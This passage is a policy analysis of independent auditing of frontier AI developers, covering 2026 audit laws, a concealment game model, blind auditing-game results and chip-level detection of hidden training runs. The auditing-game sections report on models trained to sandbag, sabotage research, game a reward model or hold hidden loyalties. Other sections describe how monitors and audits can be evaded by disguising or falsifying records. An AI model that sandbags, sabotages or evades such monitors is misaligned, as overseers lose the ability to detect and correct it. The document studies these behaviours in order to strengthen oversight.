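Anthropic also chose its own first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies are investing $1 billion in an independent audit system, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Anthropic та Accenture інвестують 1 млрд дол. у створення незалежної системи аудиту* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on CNBC's coverage. A shared investment of this size could make an evaluator reluctant to publish findings that damage its partner.

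### The rules in December 2026

In all the arrangements in the table, the developer picks the auditor or evaluator.

| Rule | Who pays | Competence the auditor must show | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer; fee can't depend on results | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of engaging experts in frontier model safety | Covered where the developer's own safety framework covers them |
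| California SB 813 (voluntary; criteria due by 2028) | Developer may pay market rates; fee can't depend on results | State designation based on qualifications, staff and methods | Criteria concern systems "in operation" |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Left open | Suitable expertise and qualifications | Developer assesses risks during development; outside evaluation comes before release |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Left open | None specified | Covered, along with deployment |

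Of these, only Illinois has a binding audit requirement. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks, including whether it has followed its own published framework. That framework must cover the risks of using models internally and the security of unreleased weights. If the developer also promises in it to keep models off the internet during reinforcement learning, giving a model internet access for three weeks is a breach that the auditor should look for. Without that promise, the auditor may have no breach to report. The developer can remove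 the promise, but it must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it, so customers and regulators would at least have a chance to notice.

The Act entitles auditors to all the materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. However, the developer may require them to read these on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking, which would make it slow and difficult to match thousands of chip-hour records to declared jobs. Findings also reach the state through the developer, which publishes a redacted copy of the report and sends the same version to the authorities. The developer must describe and justify the redactions, but regulators may still not see the evidence they need to act.

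The competence requirement mostly concerns whom the auditor has employed or hired. A firm could meet it with respected specialists who have never found a hidden training run. The Act does not require the auditor to show a success rate on known violations, so both the competent and the weak auditor in the running example might qualify.

California's governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not protect certified developers from lawsuits. AI Frontiers describes the bill as having failed, but it is referring to a version that would have protected them. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. By January 2028, a state agency must draw up criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. The grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, false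 statements in audit reports and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, so one with something to hide can go without, but a voluntary audit could also act as a signal.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts the AI audits it covers in California must be on a public register, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Auditors must be free of interests that could impair their independence and may not seek a job with a client while auditing it. The digest describes no test of skill, and clients still choose and pay their auditors. The law itself does not require anyone to audit a training run. Over time, the register could help outsiders recognise weak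 auditors if people who have seen their work report them.

Connecticut will pilot licensed verifiers from 1 July 2027 under a law that the governor signed in May 2026, according to the audit company BABL AI. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and its approval is the main check on their competence. AI Frontiers expects companies to select and pay the verifiers. Certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability, so companies have a reason to seek it for products that might lead to lawsuits. They have much less reason to invite scrutiny of a training run that nobody outside the company knows about.

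The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless they search and find nobody suitable or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. These evaluators test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but they do not search company records for undisclosed runs. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate models and to appoint independent experts to do so, which gives a public body some power to choose the evaluators.

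The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers training most directly. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main clauses. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

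The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty under it. In the running example, F would then be mainly damage to the company's reputation, and if F is small, even a good auditor deters little. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, also asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance and could benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave the question open.

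At a meeting in early December, the signatories agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board committee review by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will therefore choose their auditors before California publishes its criteria for judging them and more than a year before Illinois requires its first audit.

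## How well auditors detect hidden problems today

In the running example, a competent auditor finds a concealed run with probability 0.6, and a weak auditor finds one with probability 0.1. Neither figure was measured, and none of the audit rules compared above requires an auditor to report a measured detection rate. Ordinary audits can't be used to calculate that rate, because nobody knows how many violations the auditor missed. Researchers therefore plant problems and count how many an auditor finds.

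Researchers usually measure how well auditors detect hidden problems with a blind auditing game. A red team prepares AI models with or without a hidden flaw. A blue team examines the models without knowing which ones are flawed and gives a verdict on each, often as a probability. The researchers then compare these verdicts with the red team's records. If the set includes models without a flaw, they can also measure false alarms, which weaken deterrence.

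### Tests with flawed models

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, from 2025, describes a game in which four teams investigated a single model. The model had learned to do whatever it predicted would score well with a reward model, the AI system that rates a chatbot's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Three teams found the correct explanation for the model's behavior, the fastest after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed.

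Three successes in four attempts don't establish a high detection rate, because the teams knew something was wrong with the model and had no sound models that they could have wrongly flagged. The training data also contained documents that openly discussed the flaw and that an ordinary search could find. Anthropic doesn't expect real cases to be so convenient and advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

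The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the research organisation FAR.AI ran a harder game about sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities in a test. A developer misled in this way might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that the red team submitted two sandbagging models and three that did not sandbag. The blue team had three or four members and 160 person-hours. It could read test transcripts, question the models freely and measure their internal activity, but it could not train them. It caught one sandbagging model, wrongly flagged all three models that did not sandbag, and considered only the other sandbagging model fit for release.

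In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, which can bring out abilities a model has been withholding. The team caught the sandbagging model it had missed before, but it was no longer confident about the one it had caught, and it still accused two of the sound models. In both phases, it accused a larger share of the sound models than of the sandbagging ones. Taken literally, these results mean that a developer would have been less likely to be accused with a sandbagging model than with a sound one, so the audit would have had no deterrent effect.

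Five models are far too few to establish such a rate, and Taylor and colleagues say the experiment can't provide one. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) counts ten detection methods, but the researchers tried several only after they knew which models were sandbagging. Their later analysis suggests the blue team would probably have caught both sandbagging models if it had had time to train them on every task.

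Anthropic's next game went much better for the auditor, but the flaws were also easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared two sound models and three that sabotaged Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data, and made no special effort to hide it. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each sound model.

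The automated agent on its own identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against all three, but the agent lost most of it when it summarised and averaged thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated auditor on a larger scale, using 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The auditor could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the test could not measure how often the auditor would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

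### A test with research records

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of human auditors. One researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then repeated most of them with the aim of reaching a misleading conclusion, which produced twelve sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, spending 90 minutes of active work on each. They received the final report, the code, a log of file changes and commands, and two audits written by an AI model. They could also use other AI tools and run their own experiments.

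If a suspicion of 50 per cent or more counts as an accusation, the auditors accused 55 per cent of the sabotaged projects and 35 per cent of the honest ones. When one sabotaged and one honest project are picked at random, the auditors were more suspicious of the sabotaged one 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The margin of error on that 59 per cent runs from 37 to 77 per cent, so the auditors may have done no better than chance.

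A detection rate of 0.55 is close to that of the competent auditor in the running example, but it exceeds the false-alarm rate by only about 0.20, less than the 0.3 needed to deter the developer in that example. Lowering the threshold for accusations to 30 per cent suspicion reduces the gap to 0.09, because the auditors then catch 82 per cent of sabotaged projects but accuse 73 per cent of honest ones.

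False alarms also make it hard for a regulator to act on an accusation. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1 per cent of projects were sabotaged and the error rates stayed the same, only 1.6 per cent of accusations would be correct.

| Test | Flawed cases caught | Sound cases accused | What the auditors had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hidden objective | 3 of 4 teams, same model | Not tested | The model; training data for the three successful teams |
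| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | The models, without permission to train them |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | The models, with permission to train them |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | About 2,100 transcripts from an automated agent |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% by chat, 58.0% with the best tool | Not tested | Chat, plus one additional tool at a time |
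| Shenoy and colleagues | 30 of 55 audits | 17 of 49 audits | The full research record and the means to run experiments |

### Access, skill and the kind of flaw

Auditors' access can matter as much as their skill. In Anthropic's first game, the team that failed was the one without access to the training data. In the sandbagging game, the same people put the chance of a particular flaw at 25 per cent before they could train the model and at 96 per cent afterwards.

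But more access doesn't guarantee better results. The auditors in the research projects had almost full access and still did poorly. In the test with 56 models, tools for inspecting a model's internals generally helped less than tools that tried many different prompts, and one of them reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the automated auditor often used a tool too little or couldn't turn the evidence it produced into a correct guess.

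The saboteur test shows the effect of skill more directly, since the researcher caught three saboteurs and the automated agent caught one from the same transcripts. When Shenoy and colleagues gave the research records to nine AI models, the more capable models generally identified more of the planted flaws. Three of the strongest fully identified between 26 and 32 per cent of the flaws, compared with 17 per cent for the human auditors, but the experiment was too small to be sure that these models were better than the humans.

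An auditor can be good at finding one kind of flaw and bad at finding another. Using chat alone, the automated auditor in *AuditBench* discovered a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it also received summaries from another testing program, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the tendency to defer in 41. The research projects contained 33 planted flaws. If all of them had been equally hard to find, the four or five independent audits of each project would together have fully identified more than half, but they identified only 42 per cent. Nobody found even part of the explanation for 16 of the flaws. In one project, four of the five auditors fully identified one serious flaw, but all five missed two others.

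The model with two types of auditor gives each auditor a single detection probability, so it leaves out differences in an auditor's competence across tasks. In practice, a developer might believe that its auditor is competent at testing models but weak at reading computing records. It would then comply with the rules on testing and hide its training runs.

The games also cast doubt on the assumption that auditors know their own type. The sandbagging blue team said it was more than 90 per cent sure that each of the three sound models was sandbagging, although Taylor and colleagues think it probably exaggerated its confidence. An auditor that wrongly thinks it is competent will order log checks and pursue small breaches just as a competent one would. This may deter a developer, but the developer learns less from it about the auditor's real ability.

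### Detecting undeclared training runs

All these tests concern models or research records, but the developer in the audit game hides a training run or a breach of the rules during one. The evidence for that is mainly in the chips, the logs and employees' memories.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a system for finding large training runs that break agreed rules. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chips' memory. The developer would keep enough information about each run to prove to inspectors how those weights were produced. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

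Later proposals add "compute accounting". To prove that it did not carry out a forbidden run, a developer using the method in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) verifies all its other jobs and shows that they add up to the full capacity of its data centres. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verified jobs account for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 would be enough to run 1,250 chips for ten days, and the auditor has to find out whether the chips were idle, broken or training something during those hours.

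The job declarations may also be false. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning some of the jobs in a data centre both sides trust, to check that they ran as declared. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends putting meters on the chips themselves, ideally in a secure area that protects the measurements.

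One part of this task is telling whether chips are training a model or doing something else, such as answering users' questions. Researchers began to measure error rates for this part in 2026. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings from the chips' own sensors, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses an external probe attached to the power supply of a single chip.

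Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre. During a large training run, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm the meter can detect. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one chip drew during permitted work, then looked for departures from that pattern.

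| Study | Overall result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of readings classified correctly | 43% to 87% classified correctly |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48% to 88% of training detected, or at least 98% with an additional rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of undisguised training detected in five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected within a day |
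| Kimpson | All 188 hidden episodes of training detected | At least 99.9% of five-second samples detected |

Most of these rates are well above the running example's 0.6, but they come from favourable conditions. Rahman and Tajdari have to assume that the operator can't falsify the sensor readings. Two of the other studies used a single chip, and the data-centre study used no real measurements of a large facility. If the operator corrupts the recordings of permitted work that Kimpson's monitor depends on, the monitor can stop detecting training without any visible sign of failure.

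False alarms could be a serious problem at full scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is a weak basis for an estimate, but at that rate 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An auditor would have to combine the signals before investigating.

Imperfect monitoring can still deter a developer by making concealment take more time and computing. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In a small experiment, the most effective disguise in the data-centre study required 93 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model. A developer that hides a run to save three weeks gains little if the disguise delays training by about as long.

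### Declared runs that break the rules

None of these monitors would catch the developer that drops the isolation from its training run, because it has declared the run and the chips would draw much the same power whether or not the model could reach the internet. Kimpson and colleagues note that their method would also respond to permitted training. The detection rates in the table therefore apply mainly to places where no training should happen, such as a data centre that a company says it uses only to serve customers.

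An auditor would have to inspect network logs and security settings to discover the missing isolation. Of these tests, the study of research projects is the most like log inspection, because its auditors also read records made by someone with something to hide. But they had to judge whether an experiment's design was misleading, which is harder than telling whether a cluster had internet access. A complete network log would show whether it did, and a log with three weeks missing would at least give the auditor a reason to ask questions. Whether the auditor finds the problem probably depends less on its expertise than on whether it receives complete and unaltered logs.

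Employees may know about a violation that leaves no trace in the logs. Kimpson and colleagues list whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the ways to detect hidden training, but object that both require trust in the operator's staff. The chance of a report also depends on how many people know. As an illustration, if each of them independently had a 3 per cent chance of reporting the missing isolation, the chance of at least one report would be 46 per cent if 20 people knew and 14 per cent if five did. The real chance could be lower, because the same fear of dismissal may silence all of them.

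Whistleblowers could make the auditor's competence much less important. Suppose there is a 22 per cent chance that an employee reports the run, whoever the auditor is. The weak auditor's detection probability then rises from 0.1 to about 0.3, the level at which the developer no longer gains from concealment, whatever it believes about the auditor. This works only if the weak auditor lacks skill rather than motivation. An unmotivated auditor may ignore the report, so the employee would need to be able to go directly to a regulator.

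### Planted flaws and real ones

People who plant flaws for a test choose them partly to make the experiment usable. In the sandbagging game, each sandbagging model had to perform at least 10 percentage points below its true ability on at least one task, so that the researchers could prove the flaw existed. The rules also barred the red team from training its models to defeat some of the blue team's methods. A developer that faces a large penalty has no such restrictions and can practise defeating the methods it expects its auditor to use.

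Other features of the tests make detection harder than it might be in practice. The researcher who sabotaged the projects already knew the honest result, which a real offender often wouldn't know. His auditors had 90 minutes for each project, while a real audit can last for months, and they received no reward for being right. But they knew that about half the projects were sabotaged, so they may have been more alert than an auditor who has seen only honest developers for years.

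The most important difference is that a real offender can choose when to offend. Shenoy and colleagues required their researcher to sabotage every project assigned to him for sabotage, including some where he had no good way to do it. No human or AI auditor identified any of the planted flaws in the two attacks he rated hardest to catch, although the auditors were no less suspicious of those projects overall.

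A developer that can predict detection in the same way will hide only the runs that its auditor is likely to miss. Suppose an auditor has a 0.95 probability of finding any run in one half of the possible hidden runs, and a 0.25 probability for any run in the other half. A test on randomly chosen runs would put its detection probability at 0.6, the same as the competent auditor's in the running example. But a developer that knew which runs were in each half would comply on the first half and conceal runs in the second, so the auditor would catch only a quarter of the runs actually hidden from it.

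## The case for mandatory detection standards

A developer gains from testing its auditor, or from choosing a lenient one, only because some auditors are weak enough to make concealment pay. A detection standard would exclude those auditors. Under such a rule, an auditor may examine developers only if it has shown at least a stated detection probability on specified kinds of concealment. The argument for it has four steps:

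1. A developer conceals an unsafe run only if the gain, G, is greater than the penalty it expects, which is the detection probability times F.
2. A developer unsure of its auditor expects the average detection probability of the auditors it might have, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.
3. The law excludes every auditor whose detection probability is below a minimum, p_min, and developers know this.
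4. If p_min × F is greater than G, concealment therefore loses money on average, whatever the developer believes about its own auditor.

In the running example, G is 30 and F is 100, so p_min must exceed 0.3. If auditors falsely accuse honest developers 10 per cent of the time, honesty becomes less attractive and p_min must exceed 0.4.

Under a mandatory standard, the developer's choice depends on how far it trusts the standard, and no longer on its belief about its own auditor. Suppose the minimum detection rate is 0.35, but the developer suspects that some licensed auditors passed by luck or influence and have a rate of only 0.1. It conceals a run if it thinks the chance of having such an auditor is above 20 per cent. With a minimum of 0.5, that chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

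The minimum must also hold for every kind of run a developer might hide, because developers will choose the kinds their auditor is likely to miss.

Finally, the regulator has to act on what auditors find. If it acts on only three-quarters of reports, the auditor has to find and report more than 40 per cent of hidden runs to bring the overall probability above 0.3.

### Tests, escapes and lenient auditors

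If every auditor meets the minimum standard, a developer can still learn how good its own auditor is, but it can't profit from knowing. The table compares four ways of exploiting weak auditors, before and after a standard raises those auditors' detection probability from 0.1 to 0.35. The detection probability of competent auditors stays at 0.6.

| What the developer does | Average gain when weak auditors detect 10% | Average gain when they detect 35% |
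|---|---|---|
| Hides a run from an auditor it knows to be weak | 20 | −5 |
| Files late to test the auditor, then acts on the response | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Hides four runs in succession unless caught | 10 | −30 |
| Hides a run after choosing the less reputable of two auditors | 5 | −12.5 |

(The developer starts with a belief of 0.5 when it files late or hides several runs, and of 0.3 when it has chosen the less reputable auditor. A late filing brings a penalty of 5 if the auditor investigates, and only competent auditors do.)

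Under the standard, compliance earns zero and every alternative earns less, so complying is the developer's best choice in all four cases. Filing late now only exposes the developer to a penalty, because the developer will comply on the large run whether or not the auditor responds. The regulator can therefore keep penalties for small breaches low, which spares companies that make honest mistakes.

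Three escapes still lower the developer's belief that the auditor is competent from 0.5 to 0.19. But the detection probability the developer expects falls only from 0.48 to 0.40, and no number of escapes can take it below 0.35.

### Why the standard must be compulsory

If qualification were voluntary, developers with something to hide would hire unqualified auditors. Qualified auditors would also charge more to pay for their specialists, so honest developers that only needed a clean report would have a reason to avoid them too. A voluntary qualification could work as a signal if customers and insurers refused to deal with developers whose auditors lacked it. But a company that uses a model only internally has no customers who could refuse to buy it.

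The law would need to require auditors to qualify before they work and developers to have every covered run audited by a qualified auditor. Without the duty on developers, a company could avoid the standard by hiring no auditor, as it can under California's voluntary scheme.

Unlike a standard, a published quality rating leaves the weak auditors in business and lets developers identify them. The table shows how many developers in 100 comply from the start under each policy.

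| Policy | Half of auditors competent, one audit expected | Half competent, three audits expected | A fifth competent, one audit expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Publishing every auditor's type | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| The best approved list | 100 | 93 | 50 |
| A minimum of 0.35 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last row assumes that enough auditors can reach the minimum. If they can, the regulator no longer has a reason to keep ratings secret. A developer that learns its auditor scored 0.35 instead of 0.6 still complies, and publication lets better auditors advertise their scores.

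A standard also avoids the problem that made bounties fail in Bova and colleagues' model, where auditors stopped investing once companies behaved well. An auditor that must pass a test to keep its licence has to stay competent even if there are no real violations to find.

### Choosing the number

The minimum depends on the ratio of gain to penalty. The table shows the detection probability that the weakest permitted auditor must exceed. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 adds 0.1 to each figure.

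| Gain from concealment | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 200 | Penalty of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 120 | No auditor is good enough | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If a close race doubles the gain to 60, the minimum must exceed 0.6, which rules out even the competent auditor in the running example. Doubling the penalty to 200 would bring the minimum back to 0.3.

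Regulators don't know the gain exactly, and it differs between developers. If gains are spread evenly between 10 and 50, a minimum of 0.3 guarantees compliance from half of developers, 0.4 from three-quarters and 0.5 from all. A higher minimum makes audits more expensive and may slow useful work where the risk of disaster is low.

Auditors may be unable to reach the minimum at all, as the results of the test with research records suggest. The regulator then has to change something else:

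- **The penalty.** A law could make the developer delete whatever the hidden run produced. If this wipes out the gain of 30 on top of the existing penalty, the total loss is 130 and the required detection probability falls to 0.23.
- **The gain.** If shared tools made isolation so cheap that dropping it saved only 9, even an auditor with a detection probability of 0.1 would deter concealment.
- **The number of auditors.** Two auditors who each find 20 per cent of hidden runs find 36 per cent between them, provided their failures are independent. If they use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same runs.
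- **The records.** A rule that developers must keep complete, tamper-evident network logs would make the missing isolation easy to find for auditors who could never have reconstructed it.
- **The runs themselves.** The law could allow large training runs only in data centres whose records an auditor can check.

The last two put the burden on the developer, which usually controls how easy its work is to audit. They seem more promising than waiting for auditors to become good at reading incomplete records.

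### Precedents for a test

Nuclear safeguards already use numerical detection goals. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed values in 1977 for four quantities: how much material is significant, how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The agency accepted the values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, but not as requirements.

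An AI standard would need the same four numbers. It might require auditors to find at least 40 per cent of hidden runs above a certain size within six months, with false alarms in no more than 10 per cent of audits of honest developers. Without a minimum size, an auditor could pass by finding only enormous runs, and without a time limit, it could pass by finding runs after the developer had released the model.

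In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires everyone who examines cervical smears for signs of cancer to take a detection test at least once a year, at their own laboratory and sometimes without warning. They have two hours to examine ten slides and must score at least 90 per cent.

The Code of Federal Regulations also requires those who fail to take another ten-slide test within 45 days of being notified. If they fail again, the laboratory must retrain them and have somebody re-examine their slides until they pass a 20-slide test. If they fail a third time, they must stop examining smears until they complete at least 35 hours of further training and pass. A laboratory that ignores these rules can lose its permission to do this work and its payments from public health insurance.

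In August 2026, medical laboratories still had to treat proficiency test samples like samples from patients, according to *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*, a page from CMS, the federal agency that oversees them. Laboratories can't send the test samples to another laboratory or test them more often than usual. An AI audit firm would need a similar rule, because it could otherwise borrow specialists for the exam and send its ordinary staff to the real audits.

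Slides are much easier to prepare than hidden training runs, and cancer cells don't change their appearance in response to the test. But the precedent shows that a regulator can test individual examiners on known cases and stop those who fail from working.

### Measuring an auditor's detection rate

An AI test could follow the format of the blind auditing games, using realistic computing records, network logs and staff accounts, some with a hidden violation and some without.

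Small tests are unreliable. Suppose an auditor must find at least three of five planted runs to pass. An auditor that detects 30 per cent of hidden runs passes 16 per cent of the time, while one that detects 60 per cent passes only 68 per cent of the time. With 20 planted runs and a pass mark of ten, the pass rates become 5 and 87 per cent. Showing that false alarms are rare also takes many cases. An auditor would have to clear 29 honest cases in a row before an examiner could be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate was below 10 per cent.

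An exam measures what auditors can do when they know somebody is watching, while violations secretly planted in ordinary audits also measure whether they try. The auditors in Gujarat mostly seem to have known how to measure pollution, so an exam alone might not have exposed them.

But planted runs provide evidence slowly. If an auditor carries out five audits a year and one in ten contains a planted run, collecting 20 results will take 40 years. A regulator would therefore have to measure skill mainly by exam and use planted runs to check effort.

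Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Comparing the two sets of results can give an estimate of the detection rate without planting test cases. If second auditors find ten hidden runs and the original auditors had found four of them, the original auditors' detection rate is roughly 0.4. The estimate is too high if both auditors miss the hardest cases. If the standard deters concealment, there will also be few hidden runs to count.

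Qualifications would also have to expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, because they expect AI to change within months and traditional standards to take years. The same reasoning applies to an auditor's test score, since a new training method, a new type of chip or the loss of a few specialists could make it meaningless.

Suppose a competent auditor has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing its key staff, which would cut its detection probability from 0.6 to 0.1. On average, its detection probability falls to about 0.5 after one year, 0.42 after two, 0.36 after three and 0.3 after four. But a developer that hears the staff have left won't wait years to take advantage. Annual renewal is therefore not enough unless auditors must also report such departures and retake the test.

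### Who checks the tester

The organisation that writes the exam has its own incentives. If auditors pay for the exam and can choose between examiners, they will prefer an easy one, just as developers prefer a lenient auditor. Laboratories that read cervical smears can choose between two testing programmes, but the government approves both and publishes their annual pass rates, so a sudden rise in one programme's pass rate would at least be visible.

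Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would be a non-profit body that could pay more than a government agency, but the government would approve its standards. It could inspect auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. To keep it independent, they recommend several sources of funding, substantial board representation from outside the AI and audit industries, and a role for more than one government in appointing the board.

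Evidence that this body doesn't control would be a better check on it than another supervisor, who would also need checking. Such evidence includes repeat audits, reports from employees and hidden runs that come to light after an accident. If auditors who scored 0.5 on the exam turned out to have missed nine of the ten runs exposed in this way, the exam would probably be too easy. However, runs that come to light after an audit are disproportionately ones the auditor missed, so the regulator would also have to count the runs that auditors found.

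### Expertise and judgement

Stricter rules can make auditors less expert. Gao and Zhang (2017), in *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgement, and Audit Quality*, model an auditor who may or may not have to pay damages after missing a problem. An auditor who won't have to pay does as little work as the rules allow, while one who may have to pay works harder on risky clients and uses expertise to recognise them. A standard sets a minimum amount of work for every audit, which forces careless auditors to do more but also makes careful ones do unnecessary work on safe clients. Knowing which clients are risky is then worth less, so auditors invest less in expertise.

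Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 problems are at risky clients and 20 at safe ones, and that an auditor finds 1 per cent of a client's problems per day. An expert spends 64 days on a risky client and 16 on a safe one, and finds 54 problems. A rule requiring at least 40 days on every client raises this to 59 at first. But if expertise no longer covers its cost, auditors let it lapse, spend 40 days on every client and find 40 problems.

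The rule raises the number of problems that careless auditors find from zero to 40. On these figures, it reduces the number of problems found overall in the long run only if more than about 74 per cent of audits were already careful before the rule.

Gao and Zhang show that a stricter standard always raises fees and may lower audit quality once auditors have adjusted. They find that the best standard is lower when audits are more complex. Because any loss of quality appears late, a regulator concerned mainly with the next few years will tend to set the standard too high. They cite a 2004 American rule that required very detailed tests of companies' financial controls. The oversight board replaced it in 2007 and acknowledged that such specific requirements could encourage a checklist approach.

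A detection standard sets a required result, whereas the standard in this model sets an amount of work. An auditor can meet a detection standard without spending time on safe clients if it still finds enough of the hidden runs, so knowing where to look becomes more valuable. Gao and Zhang themselves suggest that rules on licensing and professional education could reduce the harm by regulating expertise directly.

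This reply is weaker if the exam becomes predictable. Auditors would then study the exam instead of the developers, and the standard would become another checklist. Firms that detect 60 per cent of hidden runs might also let their skills decline to the minimum, since the licence would be worth the same at either level. A minimum of 35 per cent would still deter concealment in the running example, but auditors would find fewer accidental violations.

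### Violations that move

A developer that knows what an audit covers can break the rules outside it. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that sees how an auditor has divided its attention between several kinds of harm, then decides which to reduce. In the paper's example, the first of three harms matters three times as much as each of the others. If the auditor divides its attention equally, the developer leaves 84 per cent of each harm in place. If the auditor concentrates on the first, that harm falls to 69 per cent and the other two rise to 95 per cent.

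The total falls from 4.19 to 3.97 when weighted by importance, so the shift is an improvement, though the unweighted total rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59. Burnat and Davidson therefore conclude that the effect of such a response varies. Their proof that it makes matters worse covers only a simple case with two otherwise identical kinds of harm. Their model concerns statistics that an auditor blurs to protect people's privacy, but developers could respond to an exam syllabus in the same way.

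*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a safety measure in each of 12 periods and an auditor that checks some of the reports. If the company knows which periods will be checked, it reports honestly in those and exaggerates in the others, so the auditor sees no discrepancy. This also defeats a policy of checking more often after a suspicious report, because the auditor never sees one. Keeping the chosen periods private helps, but choosing them at random doesn't if the company learns them in advance.

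The company can also avoid detection by supplying too few records. Suppose it reports a rate of 40 per cent when the true rate is 35. With 1,000 records, the auditor's margin of error is about 3 points, small enough to reveal the exaggeration, but with 100 records the margin is nearly 10 points and the report passes. One remedy in the simulation is to flag any report based on fewer than 500 records. The benchmark includes no payoffs, so it shows which tricks defeat which checks, but not what a company would choose to do.

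These results favour a detection standard that sets a separate pass mark for each method of concealment, publishes the minimum and keeps the exam questions secret. Missing records should themselves count as a finding. The examiner also has to keep adding new methods to the exam, and will sometimes learn of a method only after a developer has used it.

### Making runs hard to inspect

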